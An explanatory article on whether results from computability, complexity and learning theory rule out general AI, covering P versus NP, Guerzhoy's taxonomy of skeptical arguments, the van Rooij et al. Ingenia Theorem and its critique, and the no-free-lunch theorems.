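# Do impossibility and intractability theorems limit general AI?

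## What the theory of computation says about hard and impossible problems

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system that can do the range of cognitive work people can do. For decades, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued that such a system is mathematically impossible, or at least would need an impractical amount of computing. Some base their arguments on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. Others use problems that take too long to solve, theorems about learning, or proofs about a particular design, such as the language models behind today's chatbots. Most of the mathematics comes from the theory of computation, the study of what step-by-step procedures can do and how much time and memory they need.

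### Problems that no procedure solves

In the theory of computation, a problem is a whole family of questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n, rather than a single question such as "is 91 prime?" A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure answers every question in the family, given unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some well-defined problems are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

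To prove this, suppose a program, H, could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then we could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it loops for ever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

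Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and the proof doesn't rule out a method that sometimes gives up or makes a mistake.

A problem also counts as computable however long it takes to solve. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. No procedure can sort every mathematical statement into provable, disprovable and neither. But whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is computable, because a computer could check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols. For n = 1,000, the universe would run down long before the search ended. Almost every problem that people want to solve is computable in this sense, so it is more useful to ask how long a problem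 takes to solve.

### Growth, P and NP

Complexity theorists measure a method's running time by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. The last column of this table assumes a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

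The same machine does the 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial, growth like 2ⁿ is exponential, and a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. This definition is a convention, and Aaronson gives the obvious objection to it. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes n to the power 10,000 counts as efficient, yet the first is faster until inputs reach roughly thirty trillion symbols. Theorists keep the convention because such cases are rare, and most known polynomial methods are usable while most known exponential ones are not.

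P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the solutions are hard to find. For example, a person can quickly check a completed Sudoku grid but may need hours to solve the puzzle.

The textbook member of NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Here is a formula with three clauses:

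(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

Three variables allow eight settings. Each of the three clauses rules out a different one, so five settings work. Checking a proposed setting requires only one look at each clause, but finding a setting that works by brute force can mean trying up to 2ⁿ settings for n variables. The bottom row of the table shows the case of 100 variables.

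A reduction is a proof that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. For example, the formula above can be drawn as nine points, one for each entry in its three clauses. Two points are joined if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. The "b" of the first clause, the "b" of the second and the "not c" of the third form a triangle, which gives an answer where b is true, c is false and a can be either. A formula with m clauses gives 3m points, and the question becomes whether some m of them are all joined to one another. This is the clique problem. Since the drawing is quick to make, a fast method for clique would also give a fast method for 3-SAT.

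To show that a new problem is hard, one has to turn a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Doing the reverse, such as turning clique into 3-SAT, would show only that clique is no harder than 3-SAT.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT. A problem with this property is called NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Researchers have since shown that thousands of other problems are NP-hard, including generalised Sudoku and the travelling salesman's search for the shortest tour. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would make P equal to NP, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

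### What a hardness theorem leaves out

Suppose someone proves that a task is NP-hard. Several things that a reader might take from this do not follow.

NP-hardness proofs normally concern exact answers, and good approximate methods exist for many NP-hard problems. Someone planning a delivery route, for example, may be content with a tour slightly longer than the best one. But sometimes even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reported that an OpenAI model had proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The result is that, for certain systems of equations, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, although some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, doing noticeably better than today's approximate methods is also NP-hard.

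Hardness also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT formulas with very many variables, using programs that guess values and, at each dead end, add a clause that blocks the same mistake. These programs become very slow on some formulas, and those formulas are enough to make the problem hard in the theorist's sense. A separate theory, average-case complexity, studies how hard a problem is for typical inputs from a stated source.

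An NP-hard problem is intractable only if P ≠ NP, and many sharper results depend on stronger conjectures. One of these was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Every known method was consistent with it, and the best took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to the problem listing *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. In late October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such method, which an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

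Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new bound is still far from polynomial and gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. The results that theorists had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

Two more conjectures were refuted the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists widely believed that no method could do much better than n² steps, but an Anthropic model found one that takes about n^1.9992. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published, unedited, the reasons he had written down two years earlier for believing all three conjectures. One was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which turned out to be weak evidence.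 Another of his reasons for believing P ≠ NP was that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which was not true of the problems in the refuted conjectures.

P versus NP remains open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of a related algebraic conjecture in November had raised it to 96%. An argument that needs only P ≠ NP therefore rests on a much safer assumption than one that needs something stronger, but it is still conditional.

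Finally, these theorems describe how running time grows as inputs become large, sometimes far larger than any that occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the new 3-SAT method starts to differ from trying every setting only at about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could ever store. The theorem overturned a famous conjecture but makes no difference to any formula that anyone will ever solve. Similarly, a lower bound showing that a problem takes exponential time in the limit does not determine how long it takes at the sizes people meet. For example, 1.307ⁿ is exponential, but at n = 100 it comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, which take about seven minutes on the machine in the table.

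### Learning from examples

Modern AI systems mostly learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that people wrote. Theorists model this learning using a distribution, which assigns probabilities to different inputs, or to pairs of input and answer. The learner receives examples from the distribution and has to produce a rule that does well on new examples from the same distribution. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next.

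Learning can fail because there are too few examples to single out a good rule. It can also fail when there are plenty of examples and a good rule exists, because every known way of finding the rule takes exponential time.

Even a large amount of data can leave many rules possible. A spam filter that sees ten yes-or-no facts about each email can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of email, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for sorting them. If the filter has seen the correct label for 1,000 of these kinds, the remaining 24 could still go either way, and 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, agree with everything it has seen. To choose among them, the filter needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others, such as a preference for rules that depend on only two or three of the facts. A learner without any such preference could only memorise. The no-free-lunch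 theorems show that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen. Whether a system can learn something from a feasible amount of data therefore depends on how well its bias suits the distribution the data comes from. A theorem that ignores the bias, or allows any distribution, may have little bearing on a particular learner and a particular source of data.

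### From a theorem to a claim about AI

None of these theorems refers to intelligence. An argument from one of them to a conclusion about AI therefore needs two more parts. The first is a mathematically defined problem that stands in for thinking or conversing. The second is the premise that real AI systems could succeed only by solving that problem.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), as the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy reconstructs it in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), shows the parts clearly. The stand-in is the frame problem, the problem of working out, after each action, which facts about the world have changed and which have not. The theorem is that this problem is intractable in general, and the linking premise is that human-level thought requires solving it. The theorem can be correct even if the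 premise is false, because people may use a rough solution that works most of the time. Guerzhoy notes that nobody claims humans always solve the exact problem.

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five types by the limit they invoke. All five concern human-level language, which Guerzhoy admits is hard to define formally. One candidate definition is text that expert judges cannot tell from a person's in any setting. The last column below follows from the definitions and shows how widely each claim would apply if true.

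| Type of limit | Claim about human-level language | What it would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncomputable | No step-by-step procedure can produce it | Any ordinary computer program |
| Intractable | A procedure exists but takes too long | Any practical program |
| Unlearnable | A practical program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Language models trained on data; not other designs |
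| Insufficient capacity | Language models cannot represent it, whatever the training | That design only |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all | Any computer, whatever its output looks like |

The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem belongs in the first row. Fodor's belongs in a weaker version of the second, which Guerzhoy reserves for claims that a task *may* be intractable. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave the classic example of insufficient capacity in 1969, when they proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early and simple kind of neural network, cannot represent certain functions.

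Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many of the arguments are claims about learnability, including some that sound much stronger. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level systems need a "world model", an internal model of how the world works, and that language models do not have one. By the universal approximation theorems, a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including a world model, but it is unclear whether training on text would ever produce one. Guerzhoy also interprets Judea Pearl's argument about reasoning over interventions, or what would happen if one acted on the world, as a claim about learnability.

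The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's method. By default, the taxonomy treats any claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning, so it would misclassify a critic who meant that the design cannot contain the mechanism. The default still seems reasonable for critics who offer no proof about the design, which is most of them.

Like the hardness results they rely on, the arguments in the intractable and unlearnable rows also depend on P ≠ NP or on the stronger assumption that randomized methods cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly either. Even the arguments that Guerzhoy could state precisely in mathematical terms were far from provable, sometimes because cognitive science could not yet describe exactly what people do, and sometimes because the available theorems covered only the worst case.

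## The argument that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

Most of the arguments in the unlearnable row of Guerzhoy's taxonomy don't include a theorem. The main exception is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer what they present as a formal proof that nobody can create a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, whatever the method. They define AGI as human-level AI that can apply any belief to any new problem. They give the example of a person who plays a game of chess, works out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later uses the episode in a novel.

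They accept computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, and consider it useful for explaining the mind. They disagree with people who go from "a computer could think as we do, in principle" to "engineers can build such a computer", and then to "engineers will inevitably build one soon". They quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

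The argument uses a thought experiment in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to train a program to behave like a human. The training data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as needed from a distribution D, which describes how people behave across situations.

Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Because the thought experiment grants computationalism, at least one program that behaves like D must exist, namely whatever computation goes on in the people who produced the data. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these favorable conditions on purpose, reasoning that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for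 engineers who train on text from the internet.

The proof requires turning the story into a mathematical problem. Each situation becomes a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can get, and each behaviour becomes a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. Ingenia's program can have length at most K, which represents the available memory. The programming language has to be rich enough to describe at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar machines.

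The programs can all be fast to run, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the right one. The result would hold even if people only ever do tractable computations, a view van Rooij has defended as the "tractable cognition thesis".

The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

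Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A's response to a random situation is one that a person might give. The fraction on the right is how often a random guess would succeed, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat the guess. The other quantity, δ(n), is the probability that the training works. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", which means that for some constant d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough.

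The theorem's standard for success is very low. Suppose that n is 100 and that each situation allows only two behaviours, exactly one of which is human-like, so guessing is right half the time. If δ(n) and ε(n) both equal 1/n, Ingenia's method succeeds when one training run in a hundred gives a program that is right 51% of the time. According to the theorem, no tractable method can do even this.

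### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, like the one from 3-SAT to clique, and it starts from a problem that has nothing to do with minds. The authors call it Perfect-vs-Chance and admit that it is somewhat unnatural. Someone hands you a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k. They promise that one of two things is true:

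- The source is perfectly predictable: some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right y for x.
- The source is pure chance to small programs: no program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to identify which kind of source you have. With c = 1/2, the limit for a chance source is about 50.1% at n = 100, and at n = 10,000 it exceeds one half by less than 10⁻³⁰.

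Such extremes are hard to tell apart because a short program can produce answers that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't have the program, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with k. The argument relies on a 2022 theorem by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara that the problem is NP-hard.

Now suppose, for contradiction, that some learner solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Here is how to use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

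1. Take the unknown source and pretend that it is Ingenia's data. Each x plays the part of a situation, each y plays the part of a behaviour, and K equals k.
2. Run the learner on samples from the source. It returns a program. Since a run may work only once in a hundred tries, repeat it many times. After 500 runs, the chance that every one of them failed is below 1%.
3. Test each program on fresh samples and count how often it is right. With n = 100, a million samples are easily enough to tell 51% from 50.1%. Keep the program with the best score.
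4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If the source is perfectly predictable, a good program exists, so the learner's guarantee applies and one of the runs will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If the source is a chance source, the guarantee doesn't apply and the learner might return any program of size at most k, but by the promise no such program does noticeably better than guessing. Either way the answer is almost certainly right. Every step takes polynomial time, so the learner would give us a fast method for an NP-hard problem. The paper concludes that the learner cannot exist and calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

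The four-step method is randomised and has a small probability of error, so it yields a contradiction only if no fast randomised method of that kind can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is unproved. It implies P ≠ NP, and most complexity theorists believe it, but the abstract claims to "formally prove" intractability without mentioning the assumption.

Even with the assumption, the theorem only rules out polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues write that any attempt to scale up to human-level situations must consume an astronomical amount of resources, but the theorem doesn't establish how fast the required resources grow with n or how large n is for a human situation. The exponential time hypothesis was the usual way to get from NP-hardness to a definite rate of growth, until an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026.

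The size limit also matters more than it seems to. Step 4 requires every program the learner returns to have size at most k. If the learner could return a much larger program, that program might beat chance even when no small one does, and the test would no longer separate the two kinds of source. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as memory, and note that Ingenia can always buy more. But having more memory with the same data makes the problem easier, and the proof doesn't show that this easier problem is hard. As stated, the theorem is about finding a program close in size to the smallest one that works, which engineers who train neural networks don't require.

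### What the authors infer from it

They mainly argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They treat building an AI as a search through a space of possible programs. To claim that the search is bound to succeed in practice, they argue, you need a tractable procedure that provably finds the program if it exists, and the Ingenia Theorem shows that nobody can have one. They think it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

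This sets a high standard for people who predict AGI soon. They usually mean that present methods look likely to get there, and a method can get there without a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. Engineers solve 3-SAT formulas every day with programs that aren't guaranteed to solve every formula efficiently. The theorem does count against anyone who claims mathematical certainty, but a forecast can be reasonable without it.

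The paper also applies its argument to existing AI systems. Each was made with a tractable procedure or with a longer one that was cut short, so the paper argues that none can have solved AI-by-Learning and that all fall short of even the low standard set for Ingenia. It calls such systems "decoys", meaning that they look human-like until someone tests them properly. As evidence, it cites work from around 2023 in which speech recognisers and language models failed careful tests, and a study that traced some seemingly sudden abilities of larger models to the researchers' choice of metric.

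Accepting the whole theorem does not require accepting this conclusion. "Non-negligible" is a condition on what happens as n grows without limit, so a system that handles situations only up to some fixed size can neither strictly pass nor strictly fail it. Present systems easily meet the condition if we apply it informally. When a language model continues an English sentence, it nearly always picks a word that a person might have written there, whereas a word drawn at random from the dictionary would usually be nonsense.

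The paper's description of AI as "wrong in exponentially many situations" is also weaker than it sounds. With n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations, and a program that is right in 99.99% of them is wrong in more than 10²⁶. Immature systems would have failed the tests whether or not the theorem applied to those systems.

The authors argue that engineers can't get round the theorem by building a mind in parts, with one model for language, another for planning, and so on. If someone could tractably model every part and tractably put the parts together, they would have a tractable way to model the whole, which would contradict the theorem. So modelling at least one part, or assembling the parts, must be intractable. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show which of these steps is intractable, and the argument fails if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour.

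They make a stronger claim about large capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that each of these deals with an unlimited range of situations, so modelling even one of them is intractable for the same reason. This broader claim can be compared with what machines have in fact learned.

### The distribution in the proof

The main published objection came within weeks. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the original paper gives the symbol D two meanings. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that is "polytime-sampleable", meaning that a fast randomised procedure can generate examples from it. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, accepted the critique in 2026.

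The switch happens in step 1, when we give the learner samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source and call them human behaviour. If Ingenia's learner could learn well from people but from nothing else, it would probably fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance source. The four-step method would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction. The proof needs a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution", a phrase Guerzhoy quotes from the paper's appendix. Such a learner could learn any efficiently computable pattern. Theorists have long held that no such learner can exist, and Guerzhoy traces this view to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded computational learning theory.

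The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- For every tractable learner, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- There is one particular distribution, that of human behaviour, on which every tractable learner fails.

Given the assumption about randomised methods, the proof establishes the first claim, that every learning method fails on some problem. The paper's conclusion about AGI requires the second, that no method can solve the particular problem of learning a human-like mind from data.

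Taken literally, the second claim can't be true on the paper's own premises. One premise is that some program A, short enough to fit in Ingenia's memory, behaves as people do. A "learning method" that ignores the data and prints A would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write this method, and it's hardly learning, but Ingenia may use any method, present or future, and the definitions don't exclude this one. So no proof can show that every possible learner fails on one fixed distribution. Hardness in the complexity theorist's sense is a property of whole families of questions, because for any single question, such as whether one 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, some program prints the right answer.

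Guerzhoy draws a similar comparison with satisfiability. The problem is NP-complete, but that doesn't show that a particular formula is hard, because the formula may have a structure that makes it easy. If all its clauses have two entries rather than three, a fast method exists. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Natural images have regular patterns at several scales, human chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of random symbols. Whether this structure makes human behaviour tractable to learn is an open question, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have answered it.

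This also undoes the argument from generosity, which holds that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's because Ingenia has perfect data and a low bar. Ingenia's task is harder in one respect, since it requires success on every distribution that a fast procedure can sample, so its difficulty gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. As Guerzhoy later summarized, the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, there are functions that a fast procedure can sample but systems of this kind can't learn.

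### Proving that ImageNet is impossible

The proof would also apply to a task that machines can already do, which is another sign that something has gone wrong. Guerzhoy points out that we could replace "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof without changing any of the mathematics. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, so the photographs become the situations and the labels become the behaviours. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it with an accuracy that surprised the field.

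Guerzhoy has a simpler example that avoids two possible objections to the ImageNet one, that the network succeeded at an intractable task by luck and that ImageNet is a fixed collection with no growing n. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The images can be as large as you like, and almost any method will learn the rule quickly. Yet the proof applies to this task exactly as it applies to human behaviour. Either the paper's formal problem doesn't capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, or the proof is flawed.

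The proof does not use the generality of the human mind, so it would not help a defender to say that ImageNet and brightness are narrow tasks by comparison. Van Rooij and colleagues do regard this generality as what makes cognition so hard to model, but in their proof, situations and behaviours are strings of bits, and D is any distribution that a fast procedure can sample. A different argument might still show that the generality of human thought makes it unlearnable.

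The authors do not seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is the point, which Guerzhoy attributes to both the paper and a post by van Rooij on X, that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary distributions, only ones that a fast procedure can sample. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is too weak because it still allows sources that emit strings no human would ever produce.

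Van Rooij and Guest repeat the conclusion in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind. The article takes the 2024 theorem as established and adds that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. Much of the article doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Radboud University, where both work, announced the article with a comparison to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. Even if a system that imitated people perfectly were easy to build, it might likewise leave psychologists with no explanation of how people think.

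### What a repaired proof would have to show

Because hardness is a property of families of distributions, a repaired theorem would need a family narrow enough to reflect what we know about people but wide enough that knowing the family doesn't give away the answer. Its proof would have to reduce Perfect-vs-Chance, or some other hard problem, to learning within that family. We would also need a reason to think that actual human behaviour is one of the hard members.

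Guerzhoy thinks that such a reduction is conceivable but sees serious barriers to it. One is that nobody can write down the distribution of human behaviour or say exactly what counts as "human-like", and you can't prove a theorem about an object you can't define. Researchers might instead be able to check parts of a reduction empirically, or to prove that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, in a sense strong enough for the original proof to work. Guerzhoy would find such a proof very interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

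A more promising route is to look for a small part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow step-by-step instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm. Some algorithms produce outputs that no feasible learner could predict from examples. The standard case is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a person computed one by hand and we recorded only the inputs and outputs, the outputs would look like noise to a learner.

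Guerzhoy has several doubts about this. People have small working memories and would need pen and paper to carry out a complicated algorithm. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave this out, the problem is artificial, like trying to predict messages encrypted with a secret key that the learner never sees. Predicting those messages is impossible, but we learn nothing about minds from that. The complicated algorithms that people do carry out probably already exist as Python code, so a learner whose data include the code wouldn't have to work them out from examples.

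This route has a further problem. Ingenia wanted a program that behaves like a person, and most people can't predict the output of a hash function from examples either. Those who can compute it follow the published instructions, and a system that did the same would be behaving like a person.

A learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preferences, can make an otherwise hopeless search easy if it matches the data well. The 2012 network worked well partly because its design, in which the same small pattern detectors scan every part of a picture, suits natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy concedes that we may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that finding one is impossible. Guerzhoy also makes a separate argument from the fact that evolution has produced creatures with human language.

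Finally, even for the right family, the theorem would need to show that typical distributions are hard to learn, not just the worst cases. A family could contain a few unlearnable distributions among many easy ones, and we'd have no reason to think human behaviour was one of the few. Proving hardness for typical distributions takes stronger assumptions. Hirahara and Nanashima proved in 2025 that if the problems in NP are easy on average, then efficient learning methods exist for a wide range of sources, including sources that change while the learner is observing them.

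Equivalently, if learning from such sources is intractable, NP must be hard on average. Nobody knows how to derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP, or from the assumption behind the Ingenia Theorem. If human behaviour comes from a tractable process, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, and Ingenia may use a program of any feasible size, then a repaired proof would have to assume more than the original did or settle a famous open question.

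Such theorems do exist for abstract sources of data. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) shows that NP is hard on average exactly when a certain learning problem is hard on average. The problem is to estimate, even roughly, the length of the shortest program that fits a set of data, without assuming that any program fits perfectly. This result is much closer to what the argument about Dr. Ingenia needs, because it concerns typical data. But it doesn't identify which sources in the world are hard, so it doesn't show whether human behaviour is among them.

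## The argument that no learner can be good at everything

The proof about Dr. Ingenia treats human behaviour as if it could be almost any distribution. The older no-free-lunch theorems explicitly cover all possible problems at once. Several well-known researchers have used them to argue that general intelligence cannot exist in machines or people. The theorems are correct, and a very small example shows why.

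### A spam filter with two facts

A simpler version of the earlier spam filter sees only two facts about each email: whether the sender is known and whether the message contains a link. That leaves four kinds of email and 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. The filter has seen emails from known senders without links, which were fine, and emails from unknown senders with links, which were spam. It has not seen the other two kinds, so four of the 16 labellings agree with everything it has seen.

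Here is how three learners score on the two unseen kinds under each of those four labellings. The first learner calls an email spam if it has a link, the second calls it spam if the sender is unknown, and the third calls every email of an unseen kind "not spam".

| Known sender, link | Unknown sender, no link | Link rule | Sender rule | Always "not spam" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spam | spam | 50% | 50% | 0% |
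| spam | not spam | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| not spam | spam | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| not spam | not spam | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A fourth learner could not do better. Whichever of the four possible answers it gives for the pair, it gets both emails right in one case, both wrong in one case and one right in the other two. The same holds for the other three ways in which the seen emails might have been labelled, so every learner averages 50% over all 16 labellings.

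Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a larger version in which someone judges bowls of oatmeal by temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them. After tasting six kinds, the person is still right 50% of the time on the other two, averaged over all the labellings. The result also covers learners that nobody would call sensible, such as one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

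### The two theorems

David Wolpert proved the general version for learning in 1996. If every possible rule connecting inputs to answers counts equally, then for any set of training examples, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside that set. The theorem leaves out inputs the learner has already seen because a learner could get those right by memorising them. It also requires a suitable measure of error, such as the number of wrong answers.

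In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, where the goal is to find, for example, the lowest value of a function by trying inputs one at a time. Averaged over all possible functions, every method that never tries the same input twice does equally well, even one that moves toward higher values when looking for the lowest.

The formula behind both theorems is more useful than the theorems themselves. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a learner's expected performance is a sum over all possible rules. Each term is the probability that the world follows that rule, multiplied by the learner's score if it does. A learner therefore performs well when it scores well on the rules that are likely to be true.

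In the spam example, suppose that the labelling in which links mean spam has a 70% probability and the other three have 10% each. The link rule now scores 80% on average, the learner that always predicts "not spam" scores 50%, and the sender rule scores 20%. The three learners tie only when the probabilities balance in a particular way.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharpened theorem for search. All search methods tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set. Very few sets have this property. For functions that give yes or no for each of eight inputs, only 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible sets do.

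Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. In route planning, for example, swapping two neighbouring stops on a long tour usually changes its length only a little, so similar tours have similar lengths. If you shuffled the lengths at random among the tours, they would no longer match the distances on any map.

### The assumption that every world counts equally

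Both theorems, in their best-known form, give every possible rule the same weight. In the spam example, this makes the four labels independent coin flips, so the two seen labels carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a good reason for it. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a standard introduction to the field, von Luxburg and Schölkopf also conclude that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases.

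Wolpert doesn't believe the world is like this either, and describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool. But the theorem has a second version that averages over all possible distributions of problems, and the methods tie there too. So the fact that real problems are not uniform doesn't justify a learning method unless you also have a reason to think they differ from the uniform case in a way that suits that method.

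Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data, testing several methods on it and choosing the one that does best. Averaged over all possible rules, a scientist who always chose the method that did worst would do just as well. Nobody would choose that approach, so scientists must all be assuming something about the world that favours cross-validation, though Wolpert notes that this assumption is very hard to write down.

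Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch theorems are less damaging to machine learning than they sound. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as taking in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. Learning theorists can then prove that a method does well relative to the model. For instance, they can prove that choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data is better than choosing the rule with the most, if there is enough data for the size of the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do think the theorems establish that every learner needs some inductive bias.

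Real data also differ from the uniform case in being far more compressible. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be compressed by 20 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. Photographs, speech and written language compress by far more than that. The physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, with David Rolnick, argued in 2017 that physics favours simple patterns. For example, neighbouring things influence each other more than distant ones, and the same laws apply everywhere.

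Micah Goldblum and co-authors applied the point to modern neural networks in 2024. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data sets from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones. So a fairly general bias towards simplicity can suit many subjects that look very different. This weakens the idea that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, though a simplicity bias doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, and some simple patterns are still very hard to find.

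### Chollet and Yudkowsky

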